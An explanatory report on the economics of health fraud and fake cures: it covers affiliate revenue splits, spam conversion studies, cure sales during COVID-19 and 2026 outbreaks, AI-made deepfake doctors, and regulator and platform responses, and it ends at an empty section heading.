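# How cheap generative AI changes the economics of health fraud and fake cures

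## How does a seller of fake cures make money?

Health fraud is the sale of a product with false or unproven claims that it prevents, treats or cures a disease. The product may be a capsule, a tea, a skin patch or a bottle of drops. The trade is much older than the internet. Americans' real spending per head on patent medicines, the branded remedies of the nineteenth century, grew 114-fold between 1810 and 1939, while real output per head grew 5-fold, according to *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures* (Troesken, 2010). Since about 2024, many sellers have used generative AI (models that produce text, images, voices or video) to make fake doctors and patients, and articles, that promote their products. The effect of cheaper adverts depends on how the rest of the business makes money, and most of that business predates these models.

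### Fraud, honest error and counterfeits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff a fuller definition in *CPG Sec 120.500 Health Fraud* (1995). It covers the deceptive promotion or sale of products as effective against a disease, or as good for health, when the claim has no scientific proof. It includes sellers who act "without adequate knowledge or understanding" of the product, so a herbalist who honestly believes that a tincture cures shingles can still commit health fraud in the FDA's sense.

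Fraud ordinarily means knowing deceit, and it is disputed how much of the old remedy trade was fraud in that sense. The usual account treats patent medicines as quackery, but *A Normal Market* argues that sellers believed in their products, and that buyers and doctors of the period held the same false ideas about medicine. That defence is a poor fit for a modern advert with a made-up testimonial. A seller may sincerely believe in a mushroom extract, but he knows when he has invented a patient or made up a quote from a real doctor.

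The FDA also separates direct hazards, which are likely to injure people who use them as directed, from indirect hazards, which are likely to lead people who rely on them to delay or give up proper treatment. Direct hazards get the agency's highest priority, and inert products get a lower one. If a new inert product has an unknown economic impact and limited health significance, the FDA generally sends its promoter a warning letter. This gives sellers a reason to prefer capsules that do nothing.

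A fake cure is different from a counterfeit medicine. In 2017 the World Health Organization's member states adopted the term "falsified" for counterfeit medicines, which WHO defines as those that deliberately misrepresent their identity, composition or source. UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office, explains that the term excludes trademark disputes. With falsified malaria tablets, the false statement concerns what is in the box or who made it. A jar of turmeric capsules may contain exactly what the label lists, and the only false statement is that turmeric cures arthritis. The best-known figures in this area don't measure the trade in fake cures. WHO's *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) estimates that, in poorer and middle-income countries, a tenth or more of all medicines are either falsified or below quality standards, at a cost of $30.5 billion a year.

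### From supplier to buyer

Several businesses are usually involved in one advert. A supplier makes the goods and often posts them straight to the customer. A shop runs the website, takes the orders, arranges card payments and answers complaints. An affiliate is a marketer who finds customers for the shop and earns a commission on each sale that results. A payment service provider connects the shop to the banks that handle card payments.

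The clearest evidence on who earns what comes from McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *PharmaLeaks* (2012). They analysed the leaked accounts of three Russian affiliate programmes, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, that sold medicines online without prescription. GlavMed and SpamIt belonged to the same owners. Customers' money went to the following places:

| Share of sales | GlavMed and SpamIt, 2009 | RX-Promotion, 2010 |
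|---|---|---|
| Affiliates' commission | 36.8% | 30.2% |
| Goods | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Shipping | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Payment processing | 10% | 10% |
| Refunds | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Left for the programme before overheads | 32.7% | 22.9% |

Finding customers cost GlavMed and SpamIt five or six times as much as the pills, and RX-Promotion about four times as much. Postage also cost more than the pills. The programmes also paid for staff, web hosting, domain names and bank fines, and RX-Promotion spent $157,000 on what it recorded as "lobbying". RX-Promotion's owners kept 16.3% of sales over seven months of 2010, and the owners of GlavMed and SpamIt kept between 10% and 20% after expenses, according to chat logs.

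Both sides gain from the split. Affiliates need no shop, stock or bank, and if one programme closes they can send their traffic to another. The shop pays only for advertising that has already produced a sale. Hundreds of affiliates try out pitches at their own expense, so the shop does not have to guess which will work. It also keeps its distance from whatever the affiliates do to attract attention, but that is not a defence under American law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, tells marketers of health products that anyone who takes part in deceptive marketing is potentially liable.

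Outsiders misjudge delivery more often than any other step. When McCoy and colleagues placed several hundred orders with online pharmacies, they almost always received something. Some current sellers may send nothing. The British consumer group Which?, in *Social media platforms are failing to block dubious health ads*, found adverts on Facebook and Instagram from sellers who may have been taking money without sending anything.

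### Why buyers cannot tell

Sellers of bad products normally lose customers once buyers notice the products are bad. Economists classify goods by when buyers can tell. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying, but learns what a wine is like by drinking it (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, where the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, and the buyer may not find out even after using the product. Car repair is the standard example. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new engine (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*). Medical treatment is also a credence good.

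A customer who pays only if the car works is well protected against a mechanic who does too little, because a car does not repair itself. The same deal would not protect people who buy a cold cure, since nearly all of them recover anyway and would have to pay.

To measure how much patients improve without effective treatment, Krogsbøll and two colleagues pooled 37 trials with 2,900 patients in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (2009). Each trial had randomly assigned people to a real treatment, a placebo or nothing. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01, so a buyer of an inert capsule could expect a little under half of the improvement that treatment brought. Part of this is regression to the mean: people look for help when their symptoms are at their worst, so the next reading is likely to be better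 whatever they take. The trials covered eight conditions, including pain, nausea, depression and insomnia, and patients mostly rated themselves and knew if they were getting nothing. The results have little bearing on a growing cancer, where an inert product does fail visibly and patients are harmed by putting off treatment.

Even honest testimonials can sell a weak product if people with poor results don't write any. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with a clinical trial of the same diet. After about six months, 64 of 69 reviewers reported losing 10 kg or more, compared with 19 of 71 people in the trial. The gap is more likely due to people who lost little weight not writing reviews than to planted reviews. A seller's planted reviews should cluster around launches,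 but the gap was about the same size in every period from 1996 to 2012. In the paper's experiments, people tended to prefer a diet with typical Amazon reviews to one whose reviews matched the trial results.

In most markets, buyers would give up after a product failed them. Troesken argues that patent-medicine buyers did not, because they were still ill, so the pool of people trying one cure after another kept growing. If he is right, buyers who recover praise the product they took, and those who stay ill go on to buy from another seller.

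### The arithmetic of a campaign

A campaign is one product that a seller advertises with one set of adverts until someone stops it or the seller gives up. Its profit fits in one line:

**profit = L × v × [q × (p − g − r) − a] − F**

The values below are invented, and chosen to keep the sums easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Days before removal | 10 |
| v | Views a day | 50,000 |
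| q | Conversion rate, the share of viewers who buy | 0.0003 |
| p | Price | $60 |
| g | Goods and delivery, per sale | $8 |
| r | Refunds and payment fees, per sale | $10 |
| a | Advertising cost per view | $0.01 |
| F | Fixed cost: everything the seller spends before the first viewer sees the campaign | $3,000 |

A campaign that gets 50,000 views a day for ten days gets 500,000 views, and 3 in 10,000 viewers buy, which gives 150 buyers. The seller keeps $42 from each after goods, delivery, refunds and fees, or $6,300 in total. The views cost $5,000, which leaves $1,300. The script, performers, editing, translation, web pages and accounts cost $3,000, so the campaign loses $1,700.

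The term in square brackets is what the seller earns per view, here only 0.26 cents (1.26 cents coming in minus 1 cent going out). Because this margin is so small, small changes in the conversion rate have large effects. If a tenth more viewers bought, the $1,300 the campaign earns in ten days before fixed cost would become $1,930. If a quarter fewer bought, the seller would lose money on every view, and no saving on fixed cost could make the campaign profitable. The campaign also has to stay up long enough, since at $130 a day it needs 24 days to pay back its $3,000 fixed cost. Generative AI lowers this fixed cost most directly, and the seller pays it only once, however many people watch. If it fell below $1,300, the same ten-day campaign would make money.

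The formula treats the shop and the affiliate as one business. If they are separate, the affiliate pays for the views and the commission has to cover that cost. In the example it takes 3,333 views to find a buyer, so the affiliate needs more than $33 a sale, or 56% of the price. Commissions in the leaked pharmacy accounts were 30–40%, so those affiliates must have paid less for views or reached viewers who were more likely to buy. The example's other costs are more realistic. Goods, delivery, refunds and fees come to 30% of the price, about the same share as GlavMed and SpamIt paid in 2009.

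### What researchers measured before generative AI

For years nobody outside the trade knew q. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it without sending any spam of their own. They infiltrated Storm, a network of computers that criminals had infected and used to send spam. Eight machines under the team's control relayed orders from Storm's operators to the infected computers, and the team's software replaced the web links in those orders with links to a replica of the spammers' pharmacy. The replica worked normally until the checkout, where it returned an error page.

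Over 26 days the infected computers tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails through these relays, and about a quarter reached a mail server. The site had 10,522 visitors, and 28 of them tried to buy, with baskets worth $2,731.88 in total. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails, or every 376 visitors. All but one of the attempts were for male-enhancement products.

The sales came to less than $8 per million emails, while the going rate for sending a million was a little under $80. After the shop took half the revenue, hired spam would have had to be about 20 times cheaper to break even. Yet the pharmacy emails kept coming, so Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were running the campaign themselves and not paying for delivery. They estimated that they had seen 1.5% of the network's traffic, which would put the whole campaign's sales at roughly $7,000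 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. They warned other researchers against using their conversion rates in any other context. They had recorded only 28 purchases, and chance alone could have moved that count by a third either way.

The timing of visits also matters for L. Most visitors came within 24 hours of the email, though about a tenth came between a week and a month later. A shutdown that took more than a day would have come too late to stop most of the trade.

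*PharmaLeaks* used the sellers' own records, where earlier work had relied on inference. The owners of GlavMed and RX-Promotion had fallen out, and both sides' databases became public, apparently after the rivals hacked one another. McCoy and colleagues had earlier placed test orders with all three programmes and found every one in the leaked records, which is good evidence that the data were real. The records covered more than $185 million in sales to over a million customers. At the two larger programmes, three-quarters of orders came from the United States. GlavMed and SpamIt each gained around 3,500 new customers a week, year after year, with no sign that demand was running out.

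Sellers also made money from repeat orders, which brought in 27% of GlavMed's revenue, 38% of SpamIt's and between 9% and 23% of RX-Promotion's. The profit formula leaves these orders out. If they made up 27% of sales in the invented campaign, at the same margin and with no further advertising, they would add about $2,330 and turn the $1,700 loss into a profit of about $630.

The top tenth of affiliates brought in 75–90% of each programme's revenue. The median affiliate made $292 a year at GlavMed, $428 at RX-Promotion and $3,320 at SpamIt, which admitted members by invitation, while the five most successful each earned over $1 million in twelve months. The biggest earner, with $4.6 million, advertised on the web, not by email. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap, since affiliates who joined before 2008 produced 69% of GlavMed's revenue up to April 2010. Anyone could join an open programme,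 but very few people knew how to find buyers. Card payments were a bottleneck for the programmes themselves, with three payment providers handling 84% of GlavMed's and SpamIt's revenue.

These accounts are an imperfect guide to fake cures because much of the revenue came from erectile dysfunction drugs and related products, which made up at least three-quarters of drug revenue at GlavMed and SpamIt and about half at RX-Promotion. McCoy and colleagues could not vouch for the quality of the drugs, but they took repeat orders as a sign of satisfied customers. A buyer can tell the same evening whether an erectile dysfunction drug works, but never finds out whether a capsule prevents dementia. Sellers of fake cures probably divide their revenue in a similar way, since the split reflects the cost of affiliates, postage and card processing, but their customers may not reorder at the same rate.

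### What has changed since

Sellers can get repeat revenue without satisfied customers by using a subscription trap, in which the buyer orders a free or cheap trial and unknowingly signs up for regular deliveries. AARP's *Free Trial Scams* reports that the FTC has documented nearly $1.4 billion in consumer losses to such schemes since the late 2000s, counting only operations it flagged and shut down. In the formula, each extra charge works like a higher price. Buyers who notice the charges can ask their bank for a chargeback, which reverses the card payment and bills it to the seller. Chargebacks raise r.

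Sellers also reach buyers differently now. Spammers mainly had to get past mail filters. Today's sellers can pay a social media platform for adverts or post videos from ordinary accounts, which is free but guarantees no views. Affiliates still do much of this work. FTC lawyers described a free-trial seller whose affiliates used banners, pop-ups and sponsored search results. ABC News' *BBB*, which covers a study by the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, reports fake celebrity endorsements in the same kind of scheme.

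More recently, fake endorsements have used the faces of health experts. In December 2025, Boucher (2025) reported in the *Independent* that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had found social media accounts using AI-made videos of real health experts to direct viewers to Wellness Nest, an American supplement company. Such videos, known as deepfake doctors, show real experts saying things they never said. According to Aesthetics Journal's *HCPs impersonated in AI-generated wellness ads*, someone altered a conference talk on health inequality by David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health, so that he seemed to be discussing the menopause. Wellness Nest told Full Fact that "these affiliate accounts are 100% unaffiliated with Wellness Nest". Without leaked financial records like GlavMed's, an outsider cannot tell who, if anyone, earned a commission on the sales.

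## How did fake cures spread in past outbreaks?

Outbreaks of new or rare diseases help sellers of fake cures because frightened people are more willing to buy, and there is often no approved treatment to compete with. Sellers also seldom need a new product. Many of the cures offered in recent outbreaks were already being sold as remedies for something else, and sellers only had to change the name of the disease.

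### One bottle, many diseases

During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, online sellers marketed snake venom, vitamin C, herbs and a product called Nano Silver as treatments or cures, according to Spokane Public Radio's *FDA Cracks Down On Fake Ebola Cures Sold Online*. Others offered clove oil, oregano and homeopathic preparations to prevent infection, and a YouTube tutorial showed how to make a vaccine at home. Gary Coody, then the FDA's national health fraud coordinator, said that these products often appear "almost overnight". The FDA sent one of its warning letters to the company behind the Nano Silver claims. The company had already claimed online that Ebola had a cure, but its representative told the station that it was avoiding the legal term "treatment of disease" while it negotiated over wording.

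*FDA issues warning letters to companies selling unproven mpox treatments* (Pezenik, 2023) describes a website that promoted a herbal mpox remedy made from the purple pitcher plant, citing the plant's supposed success against smallpox in the nineteenth century. A second company sold colloidal silver, a liquid containing fine silver particles, and recommended it to parents, saying it tasted like water. The company claimed that silver could kill the virus that causes COVID-19 and might also work against mpox, herpes, influenza and RSV, a common respiratory infection. A seller can reuse such a broad claim almost unchanged when another virus starts to spread.

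### COVID-19 on Twitter and Instagram

Mackey, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Big Data, Natural Language Processing, and Deep Learning*, counted offers like these in the first months of COVID-19. They filtered more than 165 million tweets and 272,000 Instagram posts about the disease for words that suggested a questionable sale, which left 6,029,323 tweets (3 March to 11 April 2020) and 204,597 Instagram posts (5 February to 7 May).

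Software then grouped posts by the words that tended to occur together, which helped the team pick out a first set of real sales posts. They used this set to adapt a classifier they had built earlier to find illegal drug sellers, because both kinds of post describe a product and include a way to contact the seller. Four of the researchers then read the posts the classifier had flagged and removed news, warnings and ordinary conversation. This left 1,271 tweets and 596 Instagram posts, or about one in 4,700 of the filtered tweets and one in 340 of the filtered Instagram posts.

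| Product | Tweets | Instagram posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cures | 209 | 0 |
| Herbal medicines | 33 | 6 |
| Test kits | 970 | 410 |
| Masks and other protective equipment | 112 | 181 |
| Pharmaceutical drugs | 5 | 22 |

Some posts sold more than one product, so the columns add up to more than the totals. The cures included colloidal silver, lavender spray, cow dung and a $6,000 "portable hospital" that supposedly treated the virus with an electric current. Sellers of herbal remedies tended to present themselves as doctors or healers.

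Mackey and colleagues describe a first wave of cures and a second, much larger wave of test kits, but the order of the waves is less clear than the difference in size. They found cure posts from 3 March to 4 April and test-kit posts from 6 March to 10 April, so the two overlapped for about four weeks. Their Twitter collection began on 3 March, so it misses any cure posts from January or February. The timing fits the news better than a fixed sequence. Interest in colloidal silver probably grew after the broadcaster Alex Jones and the televangelist Jim Bakker promoted it. Test-kit posts jumped between 5 and 10 March, when companies were announcing new tests, and again between 7 and 10 April, amid reports of a US test shortage.

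Writing a post cost these sellers almost nothing, but few of them had an audience, and hardly anyone reacted to what they posted. No tweet got more than 50 retweets, and 1,033 of the 1,042 unique tweets got fewer than ten. Instagram posts averaged 12.5 likes. The main exception was an account with 1.5 million Instagram followers that advertised a finger-prick home test.

The method can miss a lot. It relied on keywords, so it would not find a seller who never used one of the chosen terms for the virus. The classifier looked for English sales talk and ignored pictures. Some posts had disappeared before the researchers could check them. The team didn't contact any sellers, so it couldn't confirm that the goods existed. Retweets are also a poor guide to sales, because most sellers asked buyers to get in touch by direct message, WhatsApp or email, where outsiders can't count the orders.

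### What people wanted to buy

Web searches show demand more clearly. In a 2020 research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Michael Liu and four colleagues studied searches for two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine. On 16 March 2020 Elon Musk tweeted a French study that suggested hydroxychloroquine might work against COVID-19, and on 19 March Donald Trump endorsed both drugs at a White House briefing. Searches that paired a drug's name with words such as "buy", "order" or "Amazon" rose by 442% for chloroquine and 1,389% for hydroxychloroquine. People made about 216,000 such searches in 14 days, compared with the 27,000 or so that Liu's team would otherwise have expected.

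Searches to buy chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine were still 212% and 1,167% above the expected level, respectively, after reports that a man in Arizona had died from swallowing fish-tank cleaner that contained a form of chloroquine.

Liu's team had no data on how many searchers went on to buy. *Impact of Trump's Promotion of Unproven COVID-19 Treatments and Subsequent Internet Trends* estimates that Amazon sales of herbal products advertised as containing hydroxychloroquine as an active ingredient rose by 50 after the 19 March briefing. That is far fewer than the 216,000 searches, but Amazon is only one shop. The increase shows that at least one seller of herbal products profited from the drug's publicity.

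*Event-Based Surveillance of Poisonings and Potentially Hazardous Exposures* traces the demand for ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, to an Australian laboratory study that many people misread. Health authorities across Latin America added the drug to their treatment guidelines, and people began dosing themselves. Researchers in Peru struggled to find trial participants who weren't already taking it. When the human version became scarce and expensive, people turned to the veterinary one. *Misinformation About and Interest in Chlorine Dioxide During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that searches for chlorine dioxide, a cleaning chemical promoted as a medicine, also rose in Mexico from the start of the pandemic.

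In each case, public figures, scientists or news coverage created demand that sellers had not paid for. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* examined American news coverage from 2019 to 2022 and found that "Trump" was by far the most common word near "hydroxychloroquine". Such free publicity raises the conversion rate q in the profit formula without adding to the seller's advertising costs.

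### Shortages on the dark web

Dark web marketplaces, which people reach through special browsers, sell drugs, weapons and stolen data. In *Dark Web Marketplaces and COVID-19*, Bracci, Nadini and colleagues (2020) analysed 851,199 listings from 30 of these marketplaces between 1 January and 16 November 2020 and found 788 for COVID-19 products. The first of these appeared on 28 January, five days after China quarantined Wuhan. By March vendors were offering vaccines, although no tested vaccine existed.

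Fake cures were a small part of this trade. Protective equipment such as masks and gloves made up 45% of the listings, and medicines such as hydroxychloroquine 29%. Bracci and colleagues classed only 34 listings, or 4%, as medical fraud, which included drug mixtures sold as cures and gadgets that supposedly detected the virus in the air. The median price of the medical fraud listings was $275, compared with $33 for the medicines.

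Vendors responded mainly to shortages. They began listing masks in March, when shops had run out. The listings peaked in May and had almost vanished by July, when shops had masks again. Twitter users were talking about masks more than ever by then, so public attention alone can't explain what vendors did. *The illicit trade of COVID-19 vaccines on the dark web* (2021), which covered 194 marketplaces up to July 2021, found that the pattern continued, with vendors offering fewer COVID-19 goods once the legal economy could meet demand. It also found 250 listings for approved vaccines.

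Most of the 2020 vendors were not new to the business. Of the 252 who sold COVID-19 products, only seven had more COVID-19 listings than other listings, and four of those seven had just one or two. A vendor with customers, accounts and a delivery method could add a new product by writing one more listing, which is a good reason to think that established sellers could move quickly with little effort. The counts are limited because they cover listings rather than sales, the search terms favoured English, and one vendor posted 91 of the 355 listings for protective equipment.

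### Who caused the harm?

In the spring of 2020 Iran suffered the largest recorded outbreak of methanol poisoning, as a rumour spread that drinking alcohol could prevent or cure COVID-19. Methanol is a toxic industrial alcohol that can blind or kill. The health ministry's spokesman counted 5,011 people poisoned and 525 dead by 27 April, according to Al Arabiya's *False belief poison cures coronavirus kills over 700 in Iran* (2020). The coroner's authority had already counted 728 deaths by 7 April, and a ministry adviser attributed the difference to about 200 victims who had died outside hospital. *Double trouble* (Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues, 2020) later reported 5,876 hospital admissions and 800 registered deaths up to 2 May. Methanol had killed 66 people in March and April 2019, according to *Alcohol intake in an attempt to fight COVID-19* (Aghababaeian, Hamdanieh and Ostadtaghizadeh,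 2020).

Most accounts blame Iran's methanol poisonings during COVID-19 on the rumour that drinking alcohol protected against the virus. Aghababaeian and colleagues also blame bootleggers, who sold methanol as ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. Iran bans alcoholic drinks, so drinkers can get only smuggled or homemade alcohol. In *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning*, Heidari and Sayfouri (2021) say that racketeers spread the false belief themselves, but they base this on preliminary investigations of news and media reports.

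However, *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality* (Mahdavi, Zamani and colleagues, 2022) found that few methanol poisoning patients had drunk alcohol as a COVID-19 remedy. The study covered 795 adults treated at 13 specialist centres, 84 of whom died. Staff recorded the patients' reasons for drinking the alcohol, which were recreation for 653 (82.1%) and preventing or curing COVID-19 for only 25 (3.1%). About 28 others had drunk it by accident, and the motives of 89 were unknown. Even if all 89 had drunk it as a remedy, only 14% of the patients would have done so.

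Those answers could be wrong in either direction. Some patients may have been embarrassed to admit believing a rumour, but because Iran bans alcohol, patients had at least as much reason to claim a medical motive as to hide one. The sample also includes only patients who reached 13 hospitals in 11 of Iran's 31 provinces. If the same shares applied to the 800 registered deaths, the rumour would account for between 25 and 115 of them.

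A shortage could explain many of the others. Heidari and Sayfouri describe how frightened people bought up sanitiser and then ethanol as disinfectant, and how profiteers met the demand by selling methanol as ethanol. People who drank for pleasure could therefore have been poisoned because of the pandemic without ever hearing that alcohol cured anything. Mahdavi and colleagues found that 58.5% of patients had bought from street vendors. Those vendors or their suppliers had lied about what was in the bottle, so the alcohol was a falsified product, not a fake cure. Only the patients who drank it as medicine were also victims of a false health claim, and nobody has shown that the people who spread that claim were selling anything.

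The Arizona death is also hard to blame on a seller. Fish-tank cleaner is a real product, and the man's widow said Trump's endorsement had persuaded the couple to take it. Police were still investigating when Courthouse News reported the case. The rush to buy hydroxychloroquine caused shortages for people with lupus, who depend on it.

Harm from sellers of fake cures is much harder to count. If someone trusts a silver solution, goes to hospital too late and dies, the records list a death from the disease. Financial losses are easier to see. Mackey and colleagues cite an FTC estimate of $40 million by the summer of 2020, but that covers COVID-19 fraud in general, not just fake cures.

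### Hantavirus and Ebola in 2026

In early May 2026, hantavirus, which has no approved vaccine or antiviral treatment, broke out on the Dutch cruise ship MV Hondius. Within hours of the first headlines, a Texas ear, nose and throat doctor who had promoted ivermectin during COVID-19 posted that it "should work" against hantavirus too. *Hantavirus Outbreak Revives COVID-Era False Health Claims*, by the American health policy organisation KFF, explains that no evidence supports her claim. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former member of Congress, shared the post and also recommended vitamin D and zinc. The next day the doctor offered to sell ivermectin without a prescription to her followers in Texas.

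On 17 May the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over an outbreak of the rare Bundibugyo strain of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. By early September the outbreak had 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths, and the one licensed Ebola vaccine was of uncertain value against this strain, according to *Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak surpasses 5,700 cases without a validated vaccine* (Shroff, 2026).

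Gounder (2026), in *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours*, reports that her monitoring account surfaced 640 videos about Ebola, with over 68 million views, in the 48 hours after the first confirmed reports on 15 May. A separate search for terms such as "ebola cure", "ebola bioweapon" and "ebola cover up" found 50 videos with 2.6 million views. Only some of those 50 videos made cure claims, so such claims drew a small share of the attention.

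At least one of the accounts was selling a remedy. Its video promoted Z-Stack, a supplement with zinc and vitamin D3, with the line "What virus will they come up with next to scare you?" and tags for Ebola, norovirus and hantavirus. Gounder writes that no clinical trial has tested Z-Stack. An astrologer with nearly 100,000 followers blamed outbreaks on the planets and offered paid readings in the same post. A chain email claimed that baking soda in water would stop Ebola and cure Alzheimer's disease, but Gounder doesn't identify anyone who profited from it. She argues that a treatment protocol ready within hours of an outbreak must be a reused sales pitch.

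Closer to the outbreak, claims came from people as well as from accounts. In June, two traditional healers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were "certain" they had found a remedy, according to Africanews' *Traditional healers in DRC say they can cure Ebola* (2026). A product can meet the FDA's definition of health fraud even if the person promoting it sincerely believes it works. In Uganda, fraudsters offered Ebola tests and certificates to people who thought they needed them for travel, jobs or visas, allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports. The health ministry said travellers did not need an Ebola certificate to leave the country.

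The most violent consequences had little to do with selling fake cures, and false rumours about a disease can kill even if nobody makes money from them. *As mentiras que alimentam ataques contra profissionais de saúde*, a BBC Verify investigation (Silva and Mwai, 2026), connects false claims about Ebola, including that the disease was not real, with attacks on treatment centres, assaults on health workers and disrupted burials.

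Neither Gounder nor KFF documents an AI-made doctor, patient or article in the cure claims of May 2026, though KFF discusses deepfake doctors separately in the same issue. The only faked evidence Gounder examines is a real photograph with a false caption, which an account on X used to argue that the Ebola outbreak was staged. The photograph seems to show the evacuation of the hantavirus ship. The lack of documented AI fakes is weak evidence that sellers had not used AI, since neither report describes checking the videos for it and convincing fakes are easy to miss. The two reports do show that sellers could reach the public within a day or so with a typed post or a short video about a product they already had.

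### What held sellers back

On this evidence, the cost of making adverts did little to hold back the sellers that researchers observed. Posting a tweet was free in 2020, yet Mackey and colleagues found fewer than 2,000 sales posts, and most drew few likes or retweets. Dark-web vendors needed only one listing to enter the market and left when shops restocked. Demand rose and fell with shortages, news and endorsements.

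The invented campaign from the previous section lost $1,700, but with free content it would have made $1,300. If fear had doubled the conversion rate instead, the campaign would have made $4,600 after paying its $3,000 fixed cost. That is $760 a day before the fixed cost over a ten-day panic, so a seller who spent five of those days making the advert would have given up $3,800, more than the advert cost to make. Cheap AI tools might therefore matter more in an outbreak for the days they save than for the money.

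This argument has a gap, though, because researchers can only count the sellers who took part, not those who stayed out because they couldn't afford an actor, a film crew or a translator. Nearly all the offers in these studies were plain text, stock pictures or simple listings, so they provide little evidence about the cost of an advert in which a trusted doctor seems to recommend the product in the viewer's own language. Before generative AI, that kind of advert may well have been too expensive or too slow for most sellers to make during an outbreak.

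## What did platforms and regulators do in those outbreaks, and did it work?

Most of the official response to COVID-19 fraud aimed to shorten L, the number of days a campaign stays up. Regulators told sellers to withdraw their claims and took a few sellers to court. Platforms and marketplaces removed posts, accounts and product listings. Regulators and platforms both published large totals for these actions, but the totals are a poor measure of how much fraud was left.

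### From complaint to courtroom

Between December 2002 and July 2003, the US FDA and FTC sent more than 200 warning letters and other advisories to sellers exploiting fears of terrorism and SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, according to *Protecting Americans from COVID-19 Scams* (Hermsen, 2020). Hermsen, who ran the FDA's criminal investigations office, lists colloidal silver and oregano oil among the products sold for SARS.

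On 6 March 2020 the two agencies sent their first seven COVID-19 warning letters, to sellers of teas, essential oils and colloidal silver. That month the FDA also launched Operation Quack Hack. A team of safety officers, special agents and analysts sorted incoming complaints and referred some for a warning letter, a civil suit or a criminal investigation. In other cases the team complained to the marketplace or to the registrar of the seller's domain name. By 1 July the FDA had found more than 780 fraudulent or unproven products and sent more than 80 letters. Marketplaces had removed listings for over 195 products, and registrars had taken 189 websites offline.

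A warning letter identifies the illegal claims and sets a deadline, usually 48 hours for COVID-19 claims. The FTC had sent these letters to more than 425 companies by early 2022. The FTC's *Protecting Consumers During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) explains that the agency's staff preferred letters partly because they could send one faster than they could bring a court case.

Sellers who ignored a warning letter risked a lawsuit. The Genesis II Church of Health and Healing sold chlorine dioxide as "Miracle Mineral Solution", a product the FDA had been warning about for a decade, according to *COVID-19*, an article by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. When the agencies sent the church a letter in April 2020, it replied that it would keep selling. A federal court soon ordered it to stop and made the order permanent on 9 July. Prosecutors charged four people. The FTC also sued Golden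 Sunrise Nutraceutical, which had ignored a warning and was offering a $23,000 treatment that it claimed was scientifically proven to work against COVID-19.

These measures seldom took money from sellers. A 2020 law allowed the FTC to seek fines for a first COVID-19 offence, but at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2022 one of the law's sponsors complained that the agency had brought only three such cases. The Supreme Court also ruled in April 2021 that the FTC could not obtain money under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which made it harder for the agency to get refunds for customers. A seller who obeys a letter therefore usually keeps what he has already earned. The invented campaign from the first section needs 24 days to recover its fixed cost, so if its letter arrived on day 30, the seller could comply at once and keep a profit of $900.

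Other countries took similar action. By April 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had removed more than 2,000 online scams, including 471 fake shops, according to *Products in a Pandemic*. An operation by authorities from 90 countries found 2,000 online adverts related to COVID-19 and seized more than 34,000 unlicensed or counterfeit products.

### Platform rules and removal counts

Large platforms and marketplaces banned cure claims and some product adverts. Twitter, YouTube and Facebook also put warning labels on misleading posts and tried to rank them lower in search results. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, call these "soft" remedies, in contrast to "hard" ones that remove posts and accounts. The main hard rules came later:

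| Date | Platform | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2020 | YouTube | Began removing COVID-19 misinformation |
| 3 December 2020 | Facebook | Said it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and accounts that kept posting them |
| 16 December 2020 | Twitter | Said it would remove vaccine misinformation |
| 8 February 2021 | Facebook | Extended its rule to all vaccines |
| 1 March 2021 | Twitter | Introduced "five strikes", with suspension for repeat offenders |
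| 23 November 2022 | Twitter | Stopped enforcing its medical misinformation rules |

The first of these rules came six months after the fake-cure tweets that Mackey and colleagues found in March and April 2020. Most of the rules were about vaccines, not sales. Twitter dropped its rules after less than two years.

The best-known removal count comes from Amazon, which reported taking down a million listings. Mackey and colleagues describe them as fake COVID-19 products, but *Products in a Pandemic* explains that the total also includes listings removed for price gouging, so some could have been for genuine masks sold at extortionate prices.

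Even an accurate count of removals does not measure their effect. If 10,000 sellers each relist a product 100 times, a marketplace can truthfully report a million removals while all of them are still trading. To judge the effect, an outsider would need to know how many listings stayed up, for how long, and how many people bought from them before removal. Companies also have reasons to look effective. Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen released in 2021 indicate that Facebook knew COVID-19 misinformation was a much bigger problem than it had admitted, according to Tech Policy Press.

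The FDA's figures for websites are a little more useful because they include the number of complaints as well as takedowns. Registrars took down 189 sites after just over 260 complaints, or about seven for every ten. The FDA also said companies removed nearly all the listings it reported. It did not say how long the removals took or how many sellers opened another site.

### How late were the letters?

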